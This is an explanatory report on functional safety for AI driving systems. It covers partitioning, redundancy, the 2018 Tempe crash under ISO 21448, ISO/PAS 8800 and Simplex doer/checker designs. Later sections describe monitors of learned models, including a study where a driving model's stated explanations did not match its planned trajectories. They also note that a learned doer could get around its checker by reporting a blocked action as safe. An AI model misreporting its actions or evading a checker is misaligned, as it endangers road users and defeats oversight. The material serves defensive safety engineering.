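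Without protection, a faulty AI program could overwrite a safety function's data or use so much processor time that the safety function runs late. A hypervisor, a layer of software beneath the operating systems, guards against both. It divides the computer into partitions, each with its own view of the processor and memory, as NVIDIA's *Virtualization Concepts* explains, so a program has no valid address for memory outside its partition. NVIDIA's *Service Architecture* also describes time partitioning, which reserves processor time for each partition.

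GPUs and network controllers can read and write memory without going through the main processor. Memory firewalls in the chip's internal connections therefore check where each request comes from and which address it targets, and block any that the configuration doesn't allow. Texas Instruments' *Jacinto™ 7 Safety Product Overview* (2022) also describes "isolation gaskets", fault-tolerant connections between the safety computer and resources it shares with the rest of the chip.

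The hypervisor also needs a planned response for faults inside a partition. QNX, which makes operating systems for safety-critical equipment, designed its hypervisor to shut down only the affected virtual machine if the problem is confined there. Otherwise the whole host moves to its safe state.

Partitions still share the hypervisor and often the memory chips. A GPU that fills the memory connection with legitimate requests can delay a safety function without accessing its data, so engineers have to test timing under the heaviest AI load they expect.

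### IGX Thor and two other designs

IGX Thor combines most of these measures. According to NVIDIA, its safety island has its own power, clocks and input and output connections, and the chip contains more than 22,000 safety mechanisms. That count is a poor guide to diagnostic coverage, which depends on how often the monitored parts fail and how many of their failures the mechanisms catch. Separate power and clocks can't protect the island from some faults that affect the whole chip, such as a cracked package. NVIDIA therefore puts another safety microcontroller on the carrier board, outside the main module.

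Halos Core, formerly DriveOS, is the operating-system layer. Robot makers can choose a version with Linux alone, or one with a hypervisor that separates a Linux partition for AI from a QNX partition for safety functions. NVIDIA says the hypervisor isolates safety-critical functions so that failures can't reach vehicle controls. According to NVIDIA's product page, the inspection company TÜV SÜD certified the QNX safety configurations of DriveOS 6.0 to ASIL D. This certificate doesn't show that a Linux-only robot has the same protection.

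The integrity ratings differ for design errors and random hardware faults. According to NVIDIA's June 2026 safety brief, the development process for IGX Thor's chip complies with ISO 26262 up to ASIL D. For random hardware faults, however, the chip meets ASIL B, or SIL 2 in industrial terms, and only the island reaches SIL 3. A robot maker that needs more than SIL 2 from the main processors has to combine them with other channels. The older Orin was also rated ASIL D for design errors and ASIL B for random faults. NVIDIA reports that assessors accepted the concept for a complete Orin-based system at ASIL D, a step that comes before assessment of the finished product.

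Texas Instruments' Jacinto 7 chips put more of the protection in a small lockstep computer, called an island. This island is designed to meet ASIL D for random faults, while the main part of the chip reaches ASIL B. The island can keep running if the main part crashes, hangs or needs a reset. According to the makers' figures on a common processor benchmark, Thor's island is three to six times as fast as the ASIL D processors on Jacinto chips, so it has more capacity for complex safety software.

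Tesla's 2019 computer instead duplicated the main chip. Each half of the computer had its own memory, storage, power supply and operating system, according to VentureBeat. Each half also produced a driving plan, and a lockstep processor checked that the two plans matched before the car acted on them, according to WikiChip. Comparing plans can expose a calculation error that ECC would miss, but not a mistake in software that both halves share.

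### Duplicated braking, steering and power

A backup computer is useful only if it can still control the vehicle. In 2016, Waymo described a second computer whose only job was to monitor the first and, if necessary, pull over or stop, without stopping in places such as the middle of an intersection. Waymo's backup systems also include a second drive motor for the steering and independent collision-avoidance systems that can slow or stop the car if the primary system doesn't respond.

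Daimler built similar redundancy into a Freightliner Cascadia truck that it developed to Waymo's specifications. Automotive Fleet reports that the truck has redundant braking, steering, low-voltage power and network communications. Duplicating the power and communications helps prevent a single short circuit or broken cable from disabling both brakes or both steering systems.

Wiring affects how useful the backups are. Suppose computer A can command only brake A, and computer B only brake B. If computer A and brake B both fail, computer B and brake A still work, but they aren't connected. Cross-connections solve this problem, but an electrical fault can spread along each one, so each needs its own isolation.

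Backup equipment is unused most of the time, so it also needs tests for hidden faults. A vehicle can test its second brake before a trip by using it alone to hold itself still against a small motor force.

### A correct calculation can give a wrong answer

Hardware monitors can work correctly and still miss a perception error. Suppose a neural network fails to recognise a pedestrian in dark clothing. The memory is intact, the camera's messages arrive on time with valid checksums, and the error pin keeps switching on and off as it should. Running the same network on a second chip produces the same result, so the monitors detect no fault and the car doesn't brake.

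NVIDIA acknowledges this limit in its safety design for warehouses, warning that if the lights dim and the images no longer resemble the training data, the accuracy of the AI model "can no longer be assured". This is a SOTIF hazard, which even perfect diagnostic coverage would not address.

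## How ISO 21448 treats hazards without a malfunction

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a test vehicle run by Uber's self-driving division killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. The vehicle was a Volvo XC90 fitted with Uber's own sensors and driving software, and an operator sat in the driver's seat to supervise. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the collision from the car's logs. The driving system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip.

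### The last six seconds in Tempe

| Time before impact | Speed | Classification | Prediction or action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 44 mph | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 s | 45 mph | Unknown object | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 4.2 to 2.7 s | 45 mph | Vehicle, then alternating with unknown | Stationary, or travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 s | 45 mph | Bicycle | Stationary, then travelling along the next lane |
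| 1.5 s | 44 mph | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 s | 43 mph | Bicycle | In the car's path; software holds off braking for one second |
| 0.2 s | 41 mph | Bicycle | Software sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 s | 39 mph | | Operator takes the steering wheel |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions, so it never detected that the object was moving steadily across the road. It also could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk.

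Uber added the one-second delay deliberately because it worried that false alarms would cause violent braking. When a situation called for braking harder than 7 m/s², the software waited while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. The operator got no alert when the wait began. Uber designed the software to brake hard after the delay only if that could prevent the collision entirely, not just to soften an impact. The software also limited the rate at which braking could increase to 5 m/s³. At that rate, reaching 7 m/s² would take 7 ÷ 5 = 1.4 seconds, longer than the 1.2 seconds that remained.

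The Volvo's factory emergency braking might have helped, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brake module couldn't rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with the factory system on, assuming ideal sensors. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. In a track test by Thatcham Research, a British organisation, a standard XC90 also either avoided a dummy or slowed substantially before hitting it.

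The operator was streaming a video on her phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision of operators as contributing factors.

The braking delay and the disabled Volvo system both worked as Uber intended, so neither was a failure in the ISO 26262 sense. The operator's inattention was a human lapse, not an electronic malfunction as the standard defines it. The changing classifications come closest to a failure, since nobody intended the software to mistake a person for a vehicle, but no component had broken. Uber responded by redesigning the software to keep an object's history when its classification changed, allow for jaywalkers and brake without the delay. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the new software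 recognised the woman 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and braked in time.

### Insufficiencies, triggering conditions and misuse

ISO 21448 addresses hazards that arise without a malfunction. It covers emergency intervention systems and Level 1 to Level 5 automation in series-production vehicles (ISO, 2022), so it would not have covered Uber's prototype even if it had existed in 2018. ISO began a working-draft study for a revision in July 2026. ISO's *Earth moving machinery*, a committee draft, applies the same approach to construction machines.

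The standard calls the underlying weakness a functional insufficiency. This can be an insufficiency of specification, where the developer specified incomplete or unsuitable behaviour, as when Uber's design left out jaywalking. It can also be a performance insufficiency, where the technology can't carry out the specified behaviour well enough, as with the unstable classifications.

An insufficiency can stay harmless for years until a triggering condition activates it. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, summarise the standard's definition of a triggering condition as a specific condition of a scenario that initiates a system reaction contributing to hazardous behaviour. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) turns this into a test that a simulator can run, in which a scenario counts as a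 triggering condition if, at any moment before it ends, it exposes a gap in the system's abilities that violates a safety constraint.

ISO 21448 also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse. Misuse can lead directly to a hazard, as when a driver wrongly thinks the automation is on. Indirect misuse removes a protection. ISO gives the example of a Level 2 motorway system with a driver-monitoring camera. Harm requires one condition that sends the car along a wrong trajectory, a driver too inattentive to correct it, and another condition that prevents the camera from detecting the inattention. The two conditions may not be independent. Low sun, for example, could dazzle the road-facing camera and also lead the driver to put on sunglasses that hide their eyes from the driver-monitoring camera.

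The standard excludes deliberate actions that clearly violate a system's intended use. Uber had caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018, so an operator's video streaming was by then foreseeable misuse, even if a company might want to put it in the excluded category.

### The four areas of scenarios

ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether the developer knows about them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour.

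| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1 | Area 2: evaluate the risk and reduce it by changing the function |
| **Unknown** | Area 4 | Area 3: show through testing that the remaining risk is acceptable |

Work under the standard should shrink areas 2 and 3. However, *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024) stresses that an area's size represents the number of scenarios in it, not their risk. A single scenario that is common and deadly can pose more risk than a thousand that are rare and mild.

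The Tempe crash belongs largely in area 2. Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, operators said they encountered jaywalkers, and their training covered how to respond. Uber may not have known that its software would classify a person pushing a bicycle so poorly, but it knew that people crossed there and that the software did not properly account for them.

### Spray behind a lorry

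Suppose a company is developing a driverless car for motorways, and its lidar sometimes registers the spray behind a lorry as a solid object. The car might then brake hard unnecessarily.

The work starts in Clause 5, where the engineers specify the function, its design and its operational design domain, which here includes rain. In Clause 6 they identify hazardous behaviour and ask whether the resulting hazards are generally controllable or harmless. Unintended braking can cause a rear-end collision, which is neither controllable nor harmless, so the analysis continues. At this stage the engineers also set an acceptance criterion, which defines how much risk may remain.

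Under Clause 7, the engineers look for causes in the sensors, the planning software and possible misuse, and find that the detector mistakes dense spray for a solid surface. The insufficiency is in the detector, and the triggering condition is spray at close range. The engineers judge the car's response unacceptable.

They therefore modify the function under Clause 8. They could require radar to confirm an object before the car brakes hard. Or they could restrict the function, either by making the car keep farther back from lorries in rain or by not allowing the function to be used in heavy rain. A single restriction for every situation can limit the function more than necessary. *When and How Severely* (2026) tested a learned driving model with added sensor noise and found that one overall noise limit was much too strict for four of six scenarios.

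The team returns to Clause 5 after each change, because the change may create a new hazard. If the car waits for radar confirmation to avoid false alarms, it may brake late for a person whom the radar detects poorly. Uber's one-second delay was a bad solution to the same false-alarm problem.

Once the design looks acceptable, Clause 9 requires a plan for verification and validation, with a target for each method. Clause 10 covers known scenarios, so the team drives behind lorries on a wet track and varies speed, distance and the amount of water. Under Clause 11, the team looks for scenarios that nobody listed, perhaps by varying conditions at random in simulation and by driving long distances on public roads. On one such drive, it might find that spray lit by low sun defeats the camera as well.

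According to *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), if a risk fails the acceptance criteria at any of these steps, the design goes back for modification. If the design passes, the team assembles the evidence and recommends release under Clause 12. For spray, *Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions* (2023) would include both the measures taken and the remaining risk in that evidence. Clause 13 then requires monitoring in service. If monitoring shows cars braking hard on wet roads with nothing ahead, the cycle starts again.

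### From an acceptance criterion to a validation target

A validation target is a value that developers use to argue that they have met the acceptance criterion. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) works through the standard's own example, an emergency braking system that brakes when it shouldn't. The example uses rear-end collisions caused by human drivers as the benchmark. Dividing the distance all traffic covers in a year by the number of such collisions gives the average distance between them.

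Suppose this distance is 2 million km (a round figure for illustration). If engineers cautiously treat every false braking as a collision, the car may brake falsely no more than once in 2 million km. To show this with 95% confidence, it has to drive

−ln(0.05) × 2 million km ≈ 6 million km

without a single false braking.

Most false braking harms nobody, so the standard lets engineers divide the criterion by the probability that harm follows. Suppose another car is close behind in a fifth of cases, and its driver fails to avoid a collision in a quarter of those. Then one in 20 false brakings causes a collision, so the permitted rate of false braking rises to one per 100,000 km and the test distance falls to 300,000 km.

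Spray makes this harder because the probabilities depend on the triggering condition. Reichenbächer and colleagues report that the standard requires developers to account for this. Following drivers need more room to stop on a wet road. If they fail to avoid the collision half the time instead of a quarter of the time, the permitted rate halves to one per 200,000 km.

Engineers can also separate how often a condition occurs from how badly the car handles it:

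rate of false braking = rate of spray encounters × probability of false braking per encounter.

If the car meets dense spray once every 1,000 km, it is allowed to brake falsely in at most one encounter in 200. About 600 independent encounters without false braking would support that at 95% confidence, and the team can seek out rain instead of waiting for it. But the encounter rate is only an estimate, and this calculation gives spray the entire allowance for false braking. The team has to reserve some of that allowance for other causes, which is why *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) describes separate targets for each class of scenario.

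Good results in dry weather can't replace the wet-weather tests. Patel and Jung studied lidar detectors that reject a detection when several separately trained networks disagree about it or have little confidence in it. They chose the cut-off in clear weather to limit the share of accepted detections that were wrong, then applied it unchanged in rain. When they counted each lidar frame as independent, some limits no longer held. But frames from one drive aren't independent, and when they counted whole recordings instead, they had too few to tell whether the limits held. Many of the cut-offs that did hold after a change of conditions rejected most of the correct detections, which leaves real cars out of the planner's input.

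### Arguing about scenarios nobody has thought of

Clause 11 requires developers to show with sufficient confidence that the risk from unknown hazardous scenarios meets the acceptance criteria. They can't test these scenarios one by one, so they must sample driving broadly and infer how much risk remains. The inference holds only if the sample resembles the driving the fleet will do. Six million kilometres on dry roads provide little evidence about the risk from road spray, and random variation in a simulator covers only the factors its designers included.

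Betschinske and colleagues note that the same derivation also gives infeasible test distances at higher levels of automation, where the criterion may concern very rare deaths. They reviewed ten ways to reduce the amount of test driving, including simulation and the use of earlier data, and found that all had substantial gaps and none could fully replace road tests. A draft of ISO/TS 5083, a specification for automated driving, suggested that Level 3 systems need about as much real-world test driving as current Level 2 systems. That amount is affordable, but it doesn't follow from the statistical derivation.

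### The boundary with ISO 26262

ISO 21448 is for checking that the intended function is safe, which ISO 26262 assumes. ISO acknowledges that one could interpret functional insufficiencies as systematic faults, but keeps them separate because the two need different measures.

A sensor blocked by ice can fall under ISO 26262 or ISO 21448, depending on the cause. ISO mentions such a blockage as something that can lead to hazardous behaviour, and it lists the effects of weather under both standards. If the sensor's heater has burned out, the cause is a fault under ISO 26262. If the heater works as designed but the engineers specified too little power for a northern winter, the cause is an insufficiency under ISO 21448. The software that should detect the blockage might also miss it, either because of a coding error (ISO 26262) or because thin, clear ice is hard to recognise (ISO 21448). The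 hazard is the same in all four cases. If separate teams handle the two standards, each may assume that the other has dealt with the ice, so someone has to be responsible for the whole hazard.

### Who decides what risk is unreasonable

A fair criticism of ISO 21448 is that it requires the absence of unreasonable risk but lets the developer decide what that means. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) notes that the standard doesn't supply the number or probability of hazardous scenarios but suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk. Developers can also choose among several principles for setting the criterion for acceptable risk. One requires a system to prevent more harm than it causes, and another requires it to be at least as good as comparable existing systems. A robotaxi that crashes less often than human drivers but more often than a rival's robotaxi could meet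 the first requirement but not the second.

The reply to the demand for one universal figure is that no single number would suit an emergency brake, a parking system and a robotaxi, because each can cause different harm. According to Betschinske and colleagues, the standard also requires developers to take account of relevant legislation and justify their methods and targets. This is a good answer, but it is weaker on who checks the justification, since a developer can document a lenient choice as thoroughly as a strict one. After the Tempe crash, the NTSB recommended that NHTSA make the then-voluntary safety self-assessments mandatory for companies testing automated vehicles on public roads, and evaluate them.

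## Where learned components fit in the standards

ISO 26262 controls design errors through a development process that assumes a person wrote down what the software should do. Engineers trace each written requirement to a piece of code, review that code and measure how much of it their tests execute. In a neural network, training data replaces most written requirements, and millions of numerical weights replace the logic a reviewer would read.

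### Why the software rules fit poorly

ISO/IEC TR 5469 is a technical report on AI in safety functions, which the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reproduces unchanged. It gives detecting all pedestrians as an example of a goal that is hard to specify, because engineers would have to define every form a pedestrian can take, including a person in a wheelchair. Developers instead collect labelled examples, and training adjusts a neural network's weights until its outputs match the labels. No particular weight represents wheelchair users, so nobody can trace the requirement to detect them to the part of the network that meets it.

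Code review doesn't help much either. The program that runs a network mostly multiplies and adds, and it is the same program whether the weights are good or useless. Processing one test image can execute nearly every line, so a single test may be enough for full statement coverage. In ordinary software, the structure of the code partly matches that of the problem, so an untested branch often points to an untested case. Most learned models lack this correspondence, according to TR 5469.

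Fixes to a learned component also interfere with each other. If engineers add pictures of wheelchair users to the training data, retraining changes the same weights the model uses to recognise cyclists, so they have to test everything again. In a conventional program, they can usually add a protection against one risk and test it separately.

An annex to TR 5469 reviews each software technique in IEC 61508 and finds that black-box tests, performance tests and version control still apply to learned components. Coding standards suit the libraries that run the network but are very difficult to apply to the model itself. Formal proof is possible for parts of the software but hardly possible for a whole AI application.

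### Technology classes and usage levels

TR 5469 sorts AI technology by how well existing methods cover it. In Class I, the existing functional safety standards are enough. In Class II, they cover only part of the problem, but engineers can identify additional methods that reduce the risk sufficiently. In Class III, no such methods are known. One product can contain components from several classes. The C++ libraries that a neural network runs on can be Class I, while the network itself is more likely to be Class II or III.

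The report also assigns a usage level according to what the AI does.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Possible example in a car |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety-related system, and can make decisions automatically | A detector that triggers emergency braking |
| A2 | Part of the safety-related system, but makes no automatic decisions | A network that diagnoses a failing sensor |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | A tool that helps write emergency-braking software |
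| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that cannot | A tool that helps write a diagnostic display |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | A planner whose bad plans make a checker intervene more often |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | A voice assistant in an isolated partition |

At level D, existing standards are enough for any class, because separation from the learned component protects the safety function. At the other levels, Class II needs extra requirements, and Class III has no accepted route. At levels A1 to C, the model is also assumed to have finished learning before release.

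A pedestrian detector belongs in Class II if the extra methods reduce the risk enough, and in Class III if they don't. This is hard to judge because TR 5469 describes candidate methods but doesn't set pass criteria.

Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to set requirements. BSI's reason for the project is that the general functional safety standards don't comprehensively cover AI. DIN, the German standards body, says in *Artificial intelligence* that developers will use Part 1 together with the functional safety standards that already apply to their product. The specification is still in development. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* lists Part 3, which contains examples, as a committee draft whose comment period closed on April 11, 2026.

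### How ISO/PAS 8800 connects to the other car standards

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI in series-production road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, which needs less agreement than a full international standard. Engineers analyze hazards for the whole vehicle under ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, not under ISO/PAS 8800, which applies when they assign a resulting safety requirement to an AI system. The AI may perform the function itself or act as a safety mechanism for something else.

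ISO/PAS 8800 adapts ISO 26262 for malfunctions, such as a hardware fault that corrupts a network's weights. It extends ISO 21448 to insufficiencies, such as an intact network's failure to recognise an unusual-looking pedestrian. Its scope is also wider than that of ISO 21448, which applies only where safety depends on awareness of the surroundings. ISO gives the example of an engine controller that uses AI to optimise performance, which only ISO/PAS 8800 covers.

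ISO explains that AI applications vary too much, and the technology changes too quickly, for the document to set detailed requirements. Instead, the document gives principles for building a safety argument for each project. This is reasonable, but two companies could follow the document and still accept very different miss rates.

The AI safety life cycle starts with requirements for the AI system. The team then chooses a model and architecture, prepares the data, tests the system, analyses how it could cause harm, assembles the assurance argument and monitors the system after release. The team may have to return to an earlier step at any point. BSI's *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components* (2025) applies much of this cycle to a learned object detector.

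### One requirement for a pedestrian detector

Suppose a car's camera takes ten frames a second, and the vehicle-level analysis shows that the car can stop in time if the detector finds a pedestrian in at least one of the first five frames. The AI requirement is then a limit on how often the detector misses the same person five times in a row. Tests show that it misses people in 1% of frames. If the misses are independent, the probability of five in a row is

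0.01⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰.

But frames a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical, so one miss makes the next more likely. If the detector has a 90% chance of missing again after each miss, the probability of five misses in a row is 0.01 × 0.9⁴, or about one in 150.

Now suppose most misses are independent, but there is one person in 10,000 whom the detector misses in every frame, perhaps because nobody like them appeared in the training data. The probability of five misses in a row is then at least 10⁻⁴, a million times the first figure. A fleet that encounters a million pedestrians a day would miss about 100 of them in all five frames. If all misses were independent, it would miss one pedestrian in all five frames about once in 27 years.

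The people whom the detector persistently misses add only 0.01 percentage points to its 1% miss rate, so that figure would hardly reveal the problem. Neither a faster camera nor giving the detector ten frames instead of five would help it detect them. To show with 95% confidence that the detector persistently misses fewer than one person in 10,000, the team would need to test it on about 30,000 different people and find no persistent misses. Even ten million frames would not be enough if they showed only the same thousand people.

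ISO/PAS 8800 includes guidance on refining requirements, defining the range of inputs and choosing metrics and thresholds. For this detector, the team could set separate limits for single frames, for sequences, and for groups such as wheelchair users or people lying in the road. It could also add a lidar detector. If lidar misses 1% of the people whom the camera always misses, the floor falls to 10⁻⁶. The team has to measure lidar's miss rate on those people specifically, because lidar may also do worse on them than on pedestrians in general.

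### Requirements for the data

Because the data does much of the work of a specification, ISO/PAS 8800 gives datasets a life cycle of their own. It runs from a safety analysis of the dataset through requirements, design, implementation, verification and validation to maintenance. TR 5469 sets out four questions to ask about test data, which for wheelchair users might look like this:

- Does the data include every safety-relevant scenario from the hazard analysis, such as a wheelchair user crossing at a junction?
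- Does it cover the reasonable variations, such as powered chairs, darkness, rain and a companion pushing the chair?
- Is there enough data for each of these situations, and is it diverse enough?
- Do the results stay the same when something irrelevant changes, such as the colour of the person's coat?

The team also has to look for accidental patterns in the training data. If most pictures of wheelchairs come from hospital entrances, the network may learn to rely on the entrance. TR 5469 suggests restoring the balance by collecting more data, generating some in simulation or removing real examples. It also recommends keeping test data independent of training data, if necessary by having a separate team or organisation do the testing.

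Wrong labels are one of the main causes of errors in training, and they can also make a test misleading. If the people labelling the training and test data overlook the same half-hidden pedestrians, the detector can ignore those pedestrians and still get a perfect score.

### From architecture to monitoring after release

A draft of ISO/PAS 8800 (ISO, 2024) lists possible architectural and training measures, including redundant models, training methods that make a network less sensitive to small changes, and calibration of its confidence scores. It also covers the computer that runs the final model. Developers often compress a network to fit the car's hardware, and the compressed version can make different mistakes from the original, so they need to test it too.

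The safety analysis identifies which wrong outputs could break a safety requirement and what could cause them. ISO/PAS 8800 includes an example using STPA, a method for finding unsafe control actions as well as broken parts. TR 5469 describes applying failure analysis to the training process to find sources of bias before the model goes into a vehicle.

The assurance argument then connects the evidence to the claim that the remaining risk is acceptable. For the pedestrian detector, the team might combine the result from 30,000 people with reasons to believe that those people represent the ones the car will meet. ISO/PAS 8800 has guidance on using both quantitative arguments, such as the detector's result, and arguments that rest largely on judgement, such as the reasons for believing the sample is representative.

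After release, a model's inputs can become different from its training data, which is called data drift. For example, new kinds of mobility scooter may become popular, or a carmaker may change a sensor. ISO/PAS 8800 covers field data, periodic re-evaluation of the safety argument, and retraining followed by new validation and approval. A retrained model can lose abilities that the old one had, so the earlier test results don't automatically apply to it.

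ISO marked the document for revision in February 2026. On October 7, 2026, it registered two parts of a full international standard, one for definitions and concepts and one for general requirements. More detailed parts on methods such as machine learning are to follow. Work on two supporting reports began in June, according to DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* and *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*. The second could eventually help developers agree more closely on what to measure.

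### Monitors that watch the model

Out-of-distribution detection is meant to recognise inputs unlike the training data. One method uses an autoencoder, a network trained to compress ordinary images and reconstruct them. If it reconstructs a new image badly, the image is probably unusual, and the car can slow down or switch to a fallback. This method is better suited to detecting changes that affect the whole image, such as dense fog, than one unfamiliar person on an otherwise normal street. TR 5469 warns that simple limits on the inputs are unlikely to find gaps in the training data when each input contains many values.

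Uncertainty estimates indicate how uncertain a network's output is. Developers can treat disagreement among separately trained networks as a warning, as Patel and Jung did with lidar. They can also run one network repeatedly with random parts switched off and see how much the answer changes. Using a single network's confidence score takes less computation, but the score needs calibration so that about 90% of detections scored 0.9 are correct. Even then, classifiers often give wrong answers with high confidence. A missed pedestrian is especially hard to flag because there may be no detection to score.

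These monitors are often also neural networks. A monitor trained on the same data as the detector may fail on the same inputs, so its developers have to argue that the two are independent.

### Comparing stated reasoning with the planned path

Some recent driving models write a short explanation along with each trajectory, which a monitor can compare with the trajectory. Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, studied Alpamayo 1.5, an open NVIDIA model that describes its next manoeuvre and plans 6.4 seconds of driving. They ran it in simulated scenes reconstructed from real drives and collected 150 pairs of explanations and trajectories. They chose the pairs for variety, so error rates in this sample don't represent everyday driving.

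Each explanation was first checked by hand to see whether it described the scene correctly, proposed something safe and made sense. Fifty failed, 43 because they described the scene incorrectly. One explanation proposed keeping a distance from the vehicle ahead, but that vehicle was in the next lane. Explanations of lane changes were reliable in only 16 of 42 cases, compared with 61 of 75 for staying in lane.

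Of the 100 reliable explanations, 26 came with a trajectory that didn't carry out the stated manoeuvre. The researchers built three monitors to find these mismatches. The first matched phrases in the explanation to labels for the car's motion. The second gave the explanation and the planned positions to a separate AI model, which scored how well they agreed. The third also gave that model the car's distance from the lane centre, taken from a detailed map.

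The lane information matters most on bends. In one example, the model planned to "nudge left" around a bin on a road that curved right. Relative to the lane, the car moved from 0.96 m right of centre to 0.54 m left of it, which matched the explanation. Without the lane information, the path would seem to contradict the explanation, because it ended 6.58 m to the right of the car's original heading.

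Phrase matching had an F1 score of 0.38, on a scale where a perfect monitor scores 1 and both missed mismatches and false alarms lower the score. Depending on which of four AI models was the judge, the second monitor scored 0.56 to 0.62 and the lane-aware one 0.65 to 0.82. The best version, with Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge, caught 21 of the 26 mismatches and wrongly flagged 4 of the 74 consistent pairs.

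Mismatched trajectories were unsafe more often than consistent ones (7 of 26, or 27%, compared with 2 of 74, or 3%), but most were still safe. The study also tested two monitors that don't read the explanations.

| Monitor | Unsafe trajectories flagged (of 9) | Safe trajectories flagged (of 91) |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder for unusual images, better version | 3 | 16 |
| Two-second gap to other road users | 4 | 33 |
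| Phrase matching | 2 | 20 |
| Planned positions, judged by Opus 5.5 | 5 | 28 |
| Lane-aware, judged by Opus 5.5 | 7 | 18 |

With only nine unsafe trajectories, some of these differences could be due to chance. On 15 further unsafe cases, the lane-aware monitor typically flagged 7 to 10, depending on the judge. In the main test, it also flagged 18 to 38 of the 91 safe trajectories, depending on the judge, which is far too many for it to trigger hard braking by itself.

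A more serious problem is that people had removed the unreliable explanations before this test, which a car would have to do automatically, ten times a second. Otherwise, if the model generates an explanation for moving left to overtake and then steers left towards an oncoming car, the monitor detects no mismatch. The monitor can also miss a pedestrian the model failed to detect, because the explanation and the trajectory may both be based on an empty road.

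### Should a learned component have an integrity level?

One approach is to keep learned components out of the rated safety function, at usage level C or D, as in the split between a QM planner and a conventional ASIL D checker. Existing standards then apply to the safety function. This works well when simple measurements can identify the danger, as with the steering limit on the roadworks truck. But a conventional safety function can't easily tell that a child on the pavement is about to run into the road. TR 5469 warns that if designers compensate with very tight limits, the system behaves like the limiter and the learned component brings little benefit.

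The alternative is to build rated functions from learned components, which ISO/PAS 8800 allows in principle. *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* (Kirchner, Purschke and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to do this with transformers, the type of neural network behind most large AI models. Each kind of sensor has its own encoder, which converts that sensor's data into a common internal representation. The model combines these representations to detect objects or plan. If the camera fails, the lidar encoder still supplies information. The paper compares this arrangement to the two independent channels of ASIL decomposition.

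The comparison is weak where the channels join. Both encoders feed the same fusion and output stages, so an error there can affect everything downstream. The implementation that Kirchner and colleagues describe also projects the lidar points onto the camera image and passes the combined data through one shared vision network. This removes much of the separation between the channels, and an alignment error between camera and lidar would affect the combined data. They present a concept without experiments and leave verifying independence to future work.

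Keeping learned components outside the safety-rated function is currently easier to justify where a simpler function can provide the protection. Recognising people is the difficult case because a car's safety may depend on a learned detector. Giving that detector a lower rating doesn't make its misses less dangerous, so its developers still need evidence about rare misses, such as one person in 10,000.

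## Independent checkers around the learned driver

Developers can use driving software they can't verify if a simpler checker can stop it from causing harm. Engineers developed the basic arrangement for factories and aircraft long before self-driving cars needed it.

### From Simplex to the doer/checker pair

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Lui Sha, 2008) explains the idea with a sorting problem. Engineers have verified a slow sorting program but can't verify a faster one. They run the fast program first, in its own partition, and let it rearrange the list but not add, delete or change any items. A short check then goes through the result once to confirm that it is in order. If the fast program gives a wrong answer or takes too long, the slow program sorts the list, so the final result is always correct.

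A steering command is harder to check because there is often no way to tell whether it is right. Sha's Simplex architecture checks whether the command would keep the machine in a state that a simple, trusted controller can handle. If so, the complex controller's command goes ahead, even if it is a poor one. In Sha's example, the Boeing 777, sophisticated flight-control software should keep the aircraft within the limits of a second, simpler controller that uses control laws from the older 747.

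Simplex began as a way to upgrade industrial software without stopping the plant. The standard way to make such systems reliable was to run copies of a program on several computers and use the majority's output. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) point out in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* that this method doesn't protect against design errors and makes upgrades difficult. If engineers upgrade a minority of the computers, the old ones outvote the new ones, and if they upgrade a majority, any new bug can affect the output. Simplex instead combines programs that work differently but meet the same safety requirements. Tesla's 2019 computer, which compared plans from two halves running the same software, was closer to the older method.

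Engineers often call a self-driving car's learned driving software the doer and the component that can block it the checker. This works only if the doer can't get around the checker. Engineers can test a design by imagining that the doer is malicious and knows every detail of the system. If it could still cause a crash, the doer is safety-related too, and its developers can't treat it as an ordinary QM (quality management) component. A common mistake is to let the doer override the checker by reporting that a blocked action is safe.

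### Propose, verify, plan again or override

Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, describe a version that gives the doer a second chance:

1. The doer proposes an action, such as continuing at 50 km/h.
2. The checker tests the action against its safety constraints. If the action passes, the vehicle carries it out.
3. If the action fails, the checker sends the constraints back, for example the position of an obstacle that the doer missed, and requests a new plan.
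4. The checker tests the new plan in the same way, and the vehicle carries it out if it passes.
5. If the new plan also fails, the checker overrides the doer with its own safe action, usually braking.

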